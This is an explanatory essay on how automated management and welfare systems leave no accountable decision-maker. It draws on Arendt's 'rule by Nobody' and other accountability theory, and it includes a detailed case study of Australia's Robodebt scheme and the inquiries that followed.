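# Automated management and the loss of accountable decision-makers

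## What Arendt meant by rule by Nobody

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a German-born American political theorist, called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". She meant a form of government in which people live under power but can hold no one responsible for how it treats them. Scholars have since applied her thinking to automated decision systems, which are software, from fixed formulas to learned models, whose output makes or shapes decisions about people. Public agencies use such software to raise debts against people and assess benefit claims. Firms use it to assign shifts, score staff and dismiss them. The use of software to instruct, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers is called algorithmic management. In both settings, the worry is that software may produce decisions that no identifiable person made, can explain or must answer for.

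An invented case illustrates the worry. Ines cleans offices at night for a contract cleaning company. She checks in on her phone at each building, and a scheduling program turns the check-ins into a reliability score. One day an email tells her that her score has fallen below 70 and her employment has ended. Two buildings on her round have basements without a phone signal, so the program counted her as absent while she was mopping the floor. She asks three parties about the dismissal and gets answers that are all true or nearly true. Her area manager replies that the system, not he, dismissed her and that he has no power to reinstate anyone. The software supplier's help line tells her that the supplier provides a tool and each client sets its own policy. The personnel office explains that it processes the terminations on its list and that objections go to the area manager.

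### Why nobody's rule is still rule

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt begins with the ancient Greek household, which she describes as a place where the head ruled and everyone else obeyed, while citizens who met in the city dealt with one another as equals. In this account, modern society brought the household's way of running things into public life. It expects its members to behave like one enormous family with a single interest and a single opinion, and sheer numbers enforce that expectation so well that a single ruler becomes unnecessary. The result is a kind of no-man rule, in which people still obey, but they obey an assumed common interest that nobody in particular represents.

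Arendt thought bureaucracy was the clearest case of rule by nobody. She saw it as the last stage of government in the nation-state, as one-man rule had been the first. She warned that "the rule by nobody is not necessarily no-rule" and that, under certain circumstances, it may be among the harshest and most tyrannical versions of rule. She meant that people aren't necessarily free just because no one gives them orders. Ines is out of work even though no boss wanted her gone, and the lack of a ruler has only left her with nobody to speak to about it.

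Arendt returned to the subject a decade later, during the student revolts, in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), which she expanded into a book the following year. The book starts with the traditional way of classifying governments by who rules: one person in a monarchy, a few in an oligarchy, the best in an aristocracy, and the many in a democracy. She adds bureaucracy, an intricate system of bureaus in which nobody, neither the one nor the many, is responsible. Tyranny was traditionally defined as government that does not have to give an account of itself. By that definition, she argues, rule by Nobody must be the most tyrannical government of all, since no one is left to ask for an account.

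Arendt's claim that rule by Nobody is the most tyrannical form of government follows only if tyranny is defined solely by a failure to answer for one's rule. Someone who measures tyranny by fear or bloodshed would rank a dictator's secret police far above any tax office, and Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, can hardly have disagreed. Elsewhere she qualifies the claim with "perhaps". A narrower version is harder to dispute. A tyrant may refuse to answer, but he is a person whom his subjects can petition, bargain with or overthrow, and they can do none of this to an arrangement of offices.

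Arendt argued that violence becomes more attractive as public life becomes more bureaucratic. In a fully developed bureaucracy, she wrote in the version of the essay published in The New York Review of Books, "there is nobody left with whom one could argue", and nobody to whom people could bring a grievance or on whom they could put pressure. Her account of rage explains why this leads to violence. People rage when they suspect that somebody could change their conditions and does not, which is why they don't rage at an earthquake or an incurable disease. Their rage becomes irrational when they direct it at substitutes. People subject to a bureaucracy know that humans made its decisions but cannot see who they were, so they have a reason to be angry but no proper target.

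Arendt gave little evidence that rule by Nobody leads people to violence. She cited the student rebellions in East and West, which she saw as revolts against the ruling bureaucracy, but she did not test the claim, and many people respond to impersonal bureaucracy with resignation. She also did not recommend violence, which she thought would most likely produce a more violent world.

In the same passage, Arendt argues that bureaucracy takes political freedom from everybody, including the officials. By freedom she meant the power to act, to begin something new together with others. Where all are equally powerless, she wrote, there is a tyranny without a tyrant. On her account, the area manager who says that he cannot reinstate anyone may be describing his job accurately rather than hiding behind the system.

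### The cog and the court

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, Arendt rejected the idea that nobody is to blame when nobody rules, though these passages might seem to imply it when taken alone. The lecture dates from the controversy over her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The Montréal Review reprinted the lecture in 2023.

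She calls the excuse the cog theory. Anyone who describes how a political system works has to speak of its people as cogs and wheels, each of whom could be replaced without changing the system. The description is accurate as far as it goes, and within it the standard plea of defendants after the war, that others would have done the work if they had refused, was true. But this is the viewpoint of political scientists, who judge systems and treat the responsibility of the people who run them as a marginal issue. It does not apply in a courtroom, where a particular person is on trial rather than a system or a historical trend. The judges want to know whether this person committed the crime and why. If he answers that the system did it and he was only a cog, they ask why he became a cog or remained one. A defendant who still wants to shift the responsibility can do so only by naming other people,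 who then become possible co-defendants.

Arendt wanted judges to consider the system as a circumstance of the case, much as they may consider that a thief grew up in poverty. Poverty can mitigate the thief's guilt but does not excuse the crime.

In the same lecture, she remarks that "where all are guilty, no one is". She was referring to postwar Germany, where it was fashionable for people who had done nothing to declare how guilty they felt. Very few of the criminals showed any remorse, and the general confession gave them cover. She insists that guilt makes sense only when it applies to individuals. She distinguishes it from political responsibility, which every government assumes for the deeds of its predecessors and which requires no personal wrongdoing. Organisations often blur the two. A minister or a chief executive may apologise for a faulty system and pay compensation on behalf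 of the institution. The victims may welcome this, but the apology doesn't establish who approved the system, who learned that it was failing and who let it continue.

In one paragraph of the lecture, Arendt defines bureaucracy as the rule of nobody, perhaps the cruellest form of rulership, and then says that such definitions are useless in a courtroom. The two statements are compatible. The definition describes what happens to a person who brings a grievance to an office, while the remark about courts describes what investigators can find when they have the power to summon and question people. Rule by Nobody therefore describes an arrangement without excusing anyone who takes part in it. It also follows that finding the person responsible takes work. Arendt notes that before Eichmann's trial could begin, somebody had to turn him from the holder of a numbered desk back into a man. People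 who lose a job or a benefit seldom have a prosecutor to do this for them.

### How far the analogy stretches

Arendt was writing about governments, and in the lecture about mass murder. She told her audience that most of her remarks applied to totalitarian regimes, where any public role implicated its holder in the regime's crimes and only people who withdrew from public life entirely avoided this. A personnel clerk who forwards a list of dismissals is not in that position, and it would be grotesque to equate her with Eichmann. The excuse and the reply to it have the same form in both cases, though the gravity of the acts is not comparable.

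One of Arendt's legal points also applies to automated management, in a milder form. Subordinates are legally expected to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one over which, in the words of an Israeli military court she quotes, unlawfulness flies like a black flag. Arendt objected that under Hitler the criminal orders were the normal ones, so nothing marked them out. Software can similarly make a mistaken order look routine. The program that dismissed Ines sent her name to the personnel office in the same format as the names of people who really had stopped coming to work.

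The analogy also fits firms imperfectly because an employee can leave, which a citizen mostly cannot do, and the law can hold a company's directors responsible. Somebody at the cleaning company bought the program and could switch it off, so not everyone there is equally powerless. Arendt's categories are hard to apply to workplaces too, because she seems to have placed labour and the making of things outside the sphere in which people act together as equals.

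*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), an article that reads algorithmic decisions through Arendt's work, replies to this last objection that even factories had canteens, changing rooms and union meetings, and that colleagues who discuss their work may come to rethink what it is for. Such openings lasted partly because full control over workers was difficult and costly, and management by software may close them. The article also argues that trying to convince an algorithm makes even less sense than trying to convince a rule-bound bureaucrat, so all one can do is guess which inputs the program rewards and game it. That seems right about the program, but one could still argue with the people who chose it if one knew who they were. The article does not object to algorithms in tasks where the goals are fixed and success is easy to recognise, and it grants that human hiring is often secretive too.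 It is concerned with judgments in which people still have to work out what matters.

### Weber's files

Max Weber, the German sociologist whose work is the starting point for most later accounts of bureaucracy, gives some reason to doubt that impersonal rules lead to unanswerable power. Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, contrasts the modern office with older empires and feudal states, whose rulers carried out their most important measures through personal trustees, companions and court servants. These men's powers were not precisely defined, and a subject's fate could depend on favour. Modern officials have fixed areas of competence, follow general rules that a person can learn, and keep written files. The governed can take a lower office's decision to a higher one through regulated "channels of appeal" (as another translation, in the reader *The Anthropology of the State*, puts it). Weber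 thought all this was also true of large private enterprises.

Each of these features helps a person who wants to contest a decision. The rule gives her a standard to judge it by, the file records what the official knew, the division of competence shows whose decision it was, and the hierarchy provides somebody else who can review it. This is an inference from Weber's list, not his reason for drawing it up. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia article, warns against reducing his model to a list of organisational features. The model is an ideal type, a deliberately sharpened picture with which to compare real organisations, and it belongs to his wider study of how some people come to rule over others. Weber was not enthusiastic about bureaucracy either. The introduction to the reader presents bureaucracy in his account as a dehumanised system that helps to legitimise domination and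 quell protest.

Arendt and Weber differ less about what an office looks like than about whether a complainant can reach someone with the authority to decide her case. In Weber's hierarchy she reaches such an official, while in Arendt's she goes from bureau to bureau without finding one. An automated system could fit either account. It applies the same rule to everybody and may log each step more fully than a clerk would, so some writers expect automation to improve accountability. But a system can keep a perfect log even if nobody in it has the authority to decide a complaint.

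Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, distinguishes auditability from accountability. Auditability is the capacity to reconstruct how a decision was made and check that staff followed the procedure. Accountability requires somebody who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences. He imagines a job applicant whom a firm has rejected with the help of AI. The records are complete, but the recruiter points to the software, the supplier to the statistical model, the engineers to the limits of their task and the managers to procedure. Heilbrunn also claims that organisations lose accountability as they gain auditability. The distinction is useful whether or not that claim is true, but he supports the claim only with hypothetical examples, in a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed.

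### How a decision loses its owner

Much of the literature takes its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament, or a manager and an employment tribunal. The actor has to explain and justify his conduct, the forum can question him and pass judgment, and he may face consequences. By this definition, an actor is not accountable if nobody is entitled to question his explanation or if the hearing cannot lead to consequences.

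The definition covers what has to happen after a decision, but is less specific about who can fairly be the actor. In this report, a *decision owner* is a person who had the authority, information and time to decide otherwise, and who must answer for the result. Organisations can lack decision owners in several ways, and the remedies differ.

The oldest way to lose an accountable decision-maker is to divide a decision among many people, which requires no computers. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy, each in a small way, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected two familiar answers. One holds the person at the top responsible for everything, though that person may have known nothing about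 it. The other holds the whole organisation responsible, which leaves no individual with anything specific to answer for. Arendt objected to collective guilt for the same reason. Thompson defended personal responsibility and asked what each official had contributed and whether they had acted knowingly and without compulsion. In his view, an official is not excused because someone else would have done the same.

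In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias posed a harder problem. He argued, roughly, that it is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control its behaviour. Some machines learn while they operate and so change the rules by which they act. Their makers cannot predict what they will do later, and their operators cannot control each step, so nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm that follows. A responsibility gap therefore leaves no fault to divide, whereas the problem of many hands involves too many contributors, each with a share of the fault that is hard to measure.

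Putting an unpredictable machine in charge of something important is itself a human decision, and the machine's makers and buyers knew, or could have known, that it was unpredictable. They could foresee that it would make errors, even if they may not have foreseen this particular one. How far this closes the responsibility gap is debatable, because knowing that something will go wrong is a weaker basis for blame than knowing what will. The question does not arise for many management systems, because they do not learn. If a score below 70 triggers a dismissal, for example, somebody wrote that rule. Anyone who claims a responsibility gap should first show that the system was the kind of learning machine Matthias described.

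Opacity is the inability of affected people, staff or overseers to learn why a system produced its output. Jenna Burrell, an American sociologist, distinguished three sources of it in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company or a state may keep the workings secret on purpose. The people affected may lack the technical training to understand them. Or even experts may be unable to understand them, because a learned model combines many variables in ways that match no human line of reasoning. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* gives a simple example of this third source, a spam filter that sorts messages by how often words such as "click" and "guarantee" occur. The filter doesn't use the meaning of a message, yet it sorts a fairly high share of them correctly. A court order can end secrecy, and training or an expert witness can make up for a lack of skill, but neither remedy helps much when no one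 can put a model's reasons into words. In that case, the practical choice may be whether to use the model for that kind of decision at all.

### From the counter to the code

Automation also changes who decides. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, traces this change in Dutch student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant and judges the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official fills in fields and the software does much of the judging. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software takes in the data, applies the rules and sends the letter, while the remaining staff mostly build the system, maintain it or answer questions from the public. Discretion passes to the lawyers, analysts and programmers who turn the statute into code and must settle each ambiguity in advance for all future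 cases.

Weber might have recognised this as his own principle taken to its limit. He remarked that an agency with the power to issue decrees may regulate a matter abstractly but not by separate commands for each case. A system designer works only through such general rules, which creates a new kind of distance from the people they affect. When a caseworker misreads a rule, she wrongs the people who come to her desk, but one of them may persuade her of her mistake. A designer who misreads it wrongs everyone the rule covers without meeting any of them.

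In *Bureaucracy*, an entry in a collection of keywords by the research institute Data & Society, Jennifer Raso and Victoria Adelmant argue that digital government displaces human labour rather than replacing it. In the United Kingdom's Universal Credit, a welfare payment that claimants apply for and manage online, employers report wages to the tax office, and software uses those reports to calculate each month's payment. Staff at the welfare agency generally do not understand the calculation, and they cannot correct a wrong wage figure because it came from outside the agency. In Canada, a tool sorts tourist visa applications from Chinese and Indian citizens, approves those it rates as low-risk and leaves the others to an official. An applicant who is refused may wonder what part the tool and the official each played in the decision.

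Burrell's list does not include this kind of opacity. Even if every component were simple and every participant candid, the person at the end of the process would still not know where the error arose or who could repair it. Raso and Adelmant think this opacity is far greater than the much-discussed opacity of the algorithm itself.

It also disrupts the ordinary ways of holding officials to account. Internal review depends on a senior official being able to reopen what a junior one decided. The contractors who built the software are outside that hierarchy, often on short contracts and without a civil servant's oath to serve the public. External review by a court depends on the claimant being able to name the responsible body. Raso and Adelmant say that in these dispersed systems it is nearly impossible for members of the public, and even lawyers, to do so. That may be too strong, since a claimant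 can usually name the department on the decision's letterhead. But that department may be unable to explain or correct the error, and those who could are not before the court. Officials have always shifted blame, as Raso and Adelmant acknowledge, but they now have more parties to shift it to.

### Four questions

Rule by Nobody, many hands, the responsibility gap and opacity all look alike to the person who receives the letter. To tell them apart in an actual case one has to ask:

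1. Who chose the rule or the model?
2. Who could see the reasons in this single case?
3. Who could stop the decision or reverse it?
4. Who answered for it afterwards?

Someone who owned the decision would be the answer to every one of these questions. If the answers are different people, or no one, they also show at which point the decision stopped having an owner.

Suppose investigators obtained the cleaning company's papers and found that the threshold of 70 was the supplier's default setting, which the company's operations director left in place when she signed the contract two years ago. They also found that a product designer at the supplier had decided to count a missing check-in as an absence. Both people could have foreseen that phones lose their signal in basements, so there is no responsibility gap, even though several people contributed to the outcome.

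The supplier's support staff could have opened the log and seen that the missing check-ins came from the same two buildings every week. The personnel office saw a score, the area manager saw a name and a score, and Ines saw an email. Nothing here was too complex to understand, but the people who had the log had no reason to look at it.

The area manager could have stopped the dismissal. The program gave him forty-eight hours to object before it sent the email, and he let them pass. The alert had reached him along with sixty others and did not include the reason the score had dropped. Lawyers and regulators who want a human in such a position usually ask for meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person with the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome. His involvement was rubber-stamping, which is formal approval without an independent look at the case.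 After the email had gone, only the personnel director could reinstate Ines, and no one told her so.

Nobody has answered for it yet. If the employee brings a claim, the company will have to respond as her employer, and it may pay. The operations director will have to explain why she kept the default only if somebody finds out that she made the decision and calls her to give evidence.

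## Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. Software compared the earnings recipients had reported to the welfare agency with those employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient could not explain why, the agency demanded money. Hundreds of thousands of people received such demands. Many owed nothing, and the method of calculating the debts turned out to be unlawful.

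The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an arm called Centrelink, designed and ran the scheme. It shared responsibility with the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy and legislation. In 2022 a newly elected government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. The commissioner, former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reprints a long part of her overview.

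### How a mismatch became a debt

For years before Robodebt, Human Services compared its files with tax records, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look at a case. Each year staff reviewed about 20,000 files in which the discrepancy was large and an overpayment seemed likely. A compliance officer read the file, asked the recipient about the difference and, if the two of them could not settle it, required the employer to supply more specific payment details. The officer could raise a debt only after these steps.

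Robodebt removed most of these steps. According to the overview on barnoldlaw, the department now wrote to the recipient with the total her employer had reported and directed her to a website to explain why it differed from her own declarations. If she did not reply, gave details that failed to explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had named, a step called income averaging. Employers did not have to name a period more precise than the financial year, so the software could spread the pay from a summer job over twelve months. For each fortnight in which she had drawn a benefit, the software then checked whether the averaged income was too high for the amount she had received. If it was, the software counted the excess benefit as an overpayment.

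The department then recovered the debt from current recipients by deducting it from their benefits. Former recipients had to enter a repayment plan, and if they did not respond, the department could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, recalled in Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) that Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, after she had agreed to a payment plan.

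The software simply applied fixed business rules to the data it received. The Royal Commission called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A compliance officer who suspected that someone had worked for only half the year could have asked the employer for the dates. The department still had the legal power to ask, but the scheme no longer required anyone to use it. In one of the 2019 court challenges, the applicant's lawyers argued that the department had sought her employers' records only after she sued, according to submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid.

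### A simplified example

The following figures are invented, and real benefit rules have more thresholds. A woman works for 13 fortnights of the year and earns A$2,000 in each, for a total of A$26,000. In each of the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives the full A$500 benefit she is entitled to. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She reports everything correctly.

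Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. On that income her benefit would have fallen by half of A$900, or A$450. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, or A$5,850 in all, although she owes nothing. The scheme also allowed for a 10 per cent penalty, which would add A$585.

If someone works for part of the year and draws benefits for the rest, this error can only increase her calculated debt, because averaging moves earnings from fortnights when she received no benefit into fortnights when she did. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while drawing the full benefit would owe exactly the amount the formula calculates. The formula works for people with steady earnings, but many welfare recipients have irregular ones. Australian law therefore assessed each fortnight separately,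 so that people could get help when they had little or no income.

### The reversed burden of proof

Someone who claims a debt normally has to prove it, but Robodebt required recipients to prove that they did not owe the money. The department asked people for details of earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want a former employer to learn that they had been on welfare.

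Many people never saw the first letter because the department sent it to the address it had on file, which was often years old. In 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most cases would end in averaging. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of everyone in the online program.

People who answered could end up owing as much as people who didn't. The woman in the example might have logged on, seen that her employer had reported A$26,000 for the year, and confirmed it because it was true. The website would not have warned her that the department would use her answer to raise a debt, and the notice that followed would not have explained how the debt was calculated. Holmes found that staff who set up the system had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the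 letters, so that people would have to respond online.

The penalty reversed the burden of proof a second time. According to training slides by Victoria Legal Aid (2020), the law allowed a penalty if a debt arose because someone had refused or failed to provide required information, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. An average cannot show that a person gave false information, let alone knowingly. Holmes found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for adding the penalty.

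### The people affected and the money

The Royal Commission reported that the government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Estimates of how many people received a debt are higher and vary. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, estimated about 433,000, while Bill Shorten, the minister who presented the findings, gave a figure of some 526,000 in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. The average refund was about A$1,900, but around 7,000 people were due more than A$7,000, as Victoria Legal Aid noted in 2020. The Royal Commission also found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides, according to Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025).

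The refunds returned money that the government should never have taken. Separate compensation came later, through a class action that recipients began in November 2019. The government settled a year later, on the day the trial was due to start, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, it consisted of A$112 million in interest, including legal costs. After the Royal Commission reported, the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement and added new claims. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, which Reuters said would bring the cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion.

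The Federal Court approved the further payment on 23 June 2026. According to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page by Services Australia (the agency that replaced Human Services), the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Claimants who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

The scheme also lost money. According to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, the government set it up to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. The net loss was about A$565 million before the 2025 settlement.

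### The warning that disappeared in 2015

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, Human Services approached Social Services with the idea of calculating debts from averaged income. Social Services' in-house lawyers replied that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, because the statute required officials to consider what a person had actually earned or received in each fortnight. A policy adviser made the same point and added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

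In February 2015, Human Services put the proposal to Marise Payne, its own minister, and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister. The briefing paper said the law would have to change. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposal along with the necessary changes to policy and legislation. As the responsible minister, he had been told of the legal objection and had the authority to stop the proposal or insist on a bill.

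By 3 March, officials had prepared a draft for Cabinet that left out the objection. It did not mention averaging, and it stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The planned number of reviews was still 866,857, and the expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Holmes inferred from these numbers that nobody closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped. Changing the law would also have been awkward, because the change would have had to retrospectively alter the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. On 25 March the Expenditure Review Committee, a committee of Cabinet that decides on spending, approved the scheme as one of 51 social services proposals. Its members could have refused, but the document did not include the objection that would have given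 them a reason to.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of its investigation into six people referred by Holmes, partly explains how the warning disappeared. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the revised scheme would not involve averaging, though he knew and intended that automatic averaging would be central to it. According to the computing magazine Information Age, he presented averaging as a last resort after manual investigation, though he knew the department could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand. Over three years, that would have covered about a tenth of the planned cases.

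The same investigation did not establish that Withnell had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee. The investigators thought colleagues might have persuaded him that no new law was necessary. They also blamed a rushed timetable, the department's failure to involve its own lawyers and what they called a profound ignorance of social security law. They thought that with independent legal advice, Cabinet would very likely have approved the scheme only with a change in the law, if at all.

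### The Ombudsman's inquiry of 2017

In September 2016 the department moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By Christmas, newspapers had published many accounts of demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the human services minister in December and explained the errors that averaging produced. Human Services paused the online program in January 2017 to fix some of its faults but kept averaging. Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, because it was already apparent that it was unfair and probably illegal. Instead, ministers maintained that the system had not changed and attacked its critics.

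The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry on his own initiative and asked about the scheme's legality. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient had been given the chance to provide information and had not done so. The lawyer cited no statute or court decision. Social Services sent the opinion to the Ombudsman without the contrary advice from 2014.

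When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials sent him the 2014 advice and claimed that Human Services had since changed the process so that it no longer required a new law. This was untrue, because the chance to correct the figures had always been part of the plan. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary of Social Services, had left the 2014 advice out of the first response and knowingly made misleading claims in the second.

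Her conduct only partly explains why the Ombudsman decided not to question in his report whether averaging had legal authority. By then he had two contradictory legal opinions, and Holmes considered the explanation for the contradiction unconvincing. In April 2017, after Human Services staff had contributed a good deal to the report's text, he concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. His inquiry could have ended the scheme, but ministers and officials instead cited its conclusion against critics for the next two years.

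### Individual rulings and the court case of 2019

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Those who managed to appeal sometimes won, and several tribunal members held that an average could not by itself prove a debt. Human Services then gathered other evidence for that person's case but kept averaging everyone else's income. Its own procedures required it to refer the decisions to Social Services for a possible appeal, but it did not. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so later claimants and their lawyers could not cite them. Tribunal members could cancel individual debts but had no power to stop the scheme.

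Senior officials heard the objection from others too. In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks told a legal conference that averaging was unlawful, and a Human Services lawyer in the audience sent a summary to the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In 2018 Social Services consulted a private law firm because of a tribunal ruling that relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal. The firm advised in a draft that August that the law did not permit such averaging. Social Services left the advice in draft and did not act on it.

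Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt because her income had varied. The department could defend averaging and get a ruling on it, or use other evidence to recalculate her debt as nil and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate but, at the lawyers' suggestion, also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers.

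The Solicitor-General advised in September that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged tax data that a debt existed without further evidence of steady earnings over matching periods. The in-house lawyers had written similar advice almost five years earlier. The government settled Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed a debt. On 19 November, the minister for government services announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averages alone. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes Holmes crediting Renee Leon, Campbell's successor as head of Human Services, with taking the first steps to end the scheme.

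### The corruption findings of 2026

Holmes put her allegations against the six people in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing later proceedings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints from the public, its inspector found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision, and an investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner with no such conflict. She held 35 days of private hearings and examined all six.

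The commission published its findings on 11 March 2026. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services officials in 2015, and that Wilson had done so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four were Morrison, Campbell, Catherine Halbert of Social Services and Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer of Human Services, and the commission found that they had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it.

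The two inquiries disagreed on some points. Holmes had alleged that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled and that his evidence about a long-standing practice of averaging was untrue. The anti-corruption investigators concluded that he had been entitled to rely on his officials' advice, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) argued that the new report had cleared him on both points. Human Services had used averaging before Robodebt, but Holmes described that use as limited and often agreed to by the recipient, whereas Robodebt applied it automatically.

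Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution on the basis of the report. The commission can compel witnesses to answer questions even if the answers incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them in a criminal trial. Withnell admitted to the investigators that he had drafted the changes that made the proposal appear not to use averaging. The deputy commissioner thought that without his admissions, a court would have reasonable doubt about what he had done and known. She reached a similar view about Wilson, and wrote that she would otherwise have considered it appropriate to refer both to prosecutors. The two might never have made these admissions voluntarily, so the investigation did not necessarily prevent a prosecution.

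### Was Nobody responsible?

For people who received debt notices, Robodebt came close to rule by Nobody. The letter gave no telephone number for the officials responsible, the notice did not explain the calculation, and in many cases no official had examined the person's file. The court's declaration referred to a decision-maker who has to be satisfied that a debt exists, but the scheme's designers had hoped to do without one in most cases.

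Officials at Human Services devised the rule itself, Morrison authorised its development, and a Cabinet committee adopted it. Its main calculation was a division that anyone could check with a calculator. There was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because the system did not learn and lawyers had predicted the error in writing. The reasons for an individual debt were hard to see because the department did not explain them, and even its own compliance officers struggled with the system.

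Many people could have stopped the scheme, but those with the authority to do so often lacked the relevant knowledge. The lawyers at Social Services knew the objection in 2014 but could not veto the proposal. The Cabinet committee could veto it, but officials had removed the objection from the document the committee saw. Morrison had both the authority and, in February 2015, a written warning. Whether he was responsible for the decision depends on how far a minister may trust a later document that no longer mentions the problem. If ministers may always trust such a document, officials can relieve them of responsibility by leaving something out. Monash Lens
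 similarly complains that ministers can escape blame by saying that nobody advised them.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse from 2017 onward. Campbell received the summary of Hanks's paper, and Social Services had the law firm's draft in 2018. Holmes alleged that Campbell had stopped work on a request for legal advice in January 2017 to keep the illegality from the Ombudsman, and that Musolino had overstated the legal arguments for averaging when Leon questioned them in 2018. The finding that neither woman acted corruptly does not settle whether the department's leaders should have stopped the scheme once they had heard the objection.

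The government, as an institution, answered for the debts. Morrison apologised for the scheme as prime minister in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and public money paid for the refunds and settlements. The findings against Withnell and Wilson came more than ten years after the first decisions. They concern what the two told other officials rather than responsibility for the debts themselves, partly because the anti-corruption commission had to decide whether six people had acted corruptly at particular moments, not re-examine the whole scheme. Holmes also referred people to the federal police, a legal professional body, the public service commissioner and heads of departments. The Attorney-General told parliament in March 2026 that all these investigations had ended.

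In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, independent member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) blamed Robodebt on a culture in which ministers and departments put budget savings above people's lives, rather than on a couple of bad actors. That culture explains why so many officials went along with the scheme, but under Arendt's distinction between judging a system and judging a person, it does not excuse those who hid the legal advice. Finding those officials was difficult. By the Robodebt Royal Commission's own count, Holmes heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government.

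### Automated decisions since Robodebt

In the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Holmes made two recommendations directly about automation. The first was that the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. People should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The second was for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek say in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* that ministers have accepted the commission's recommendations fully or in principle.

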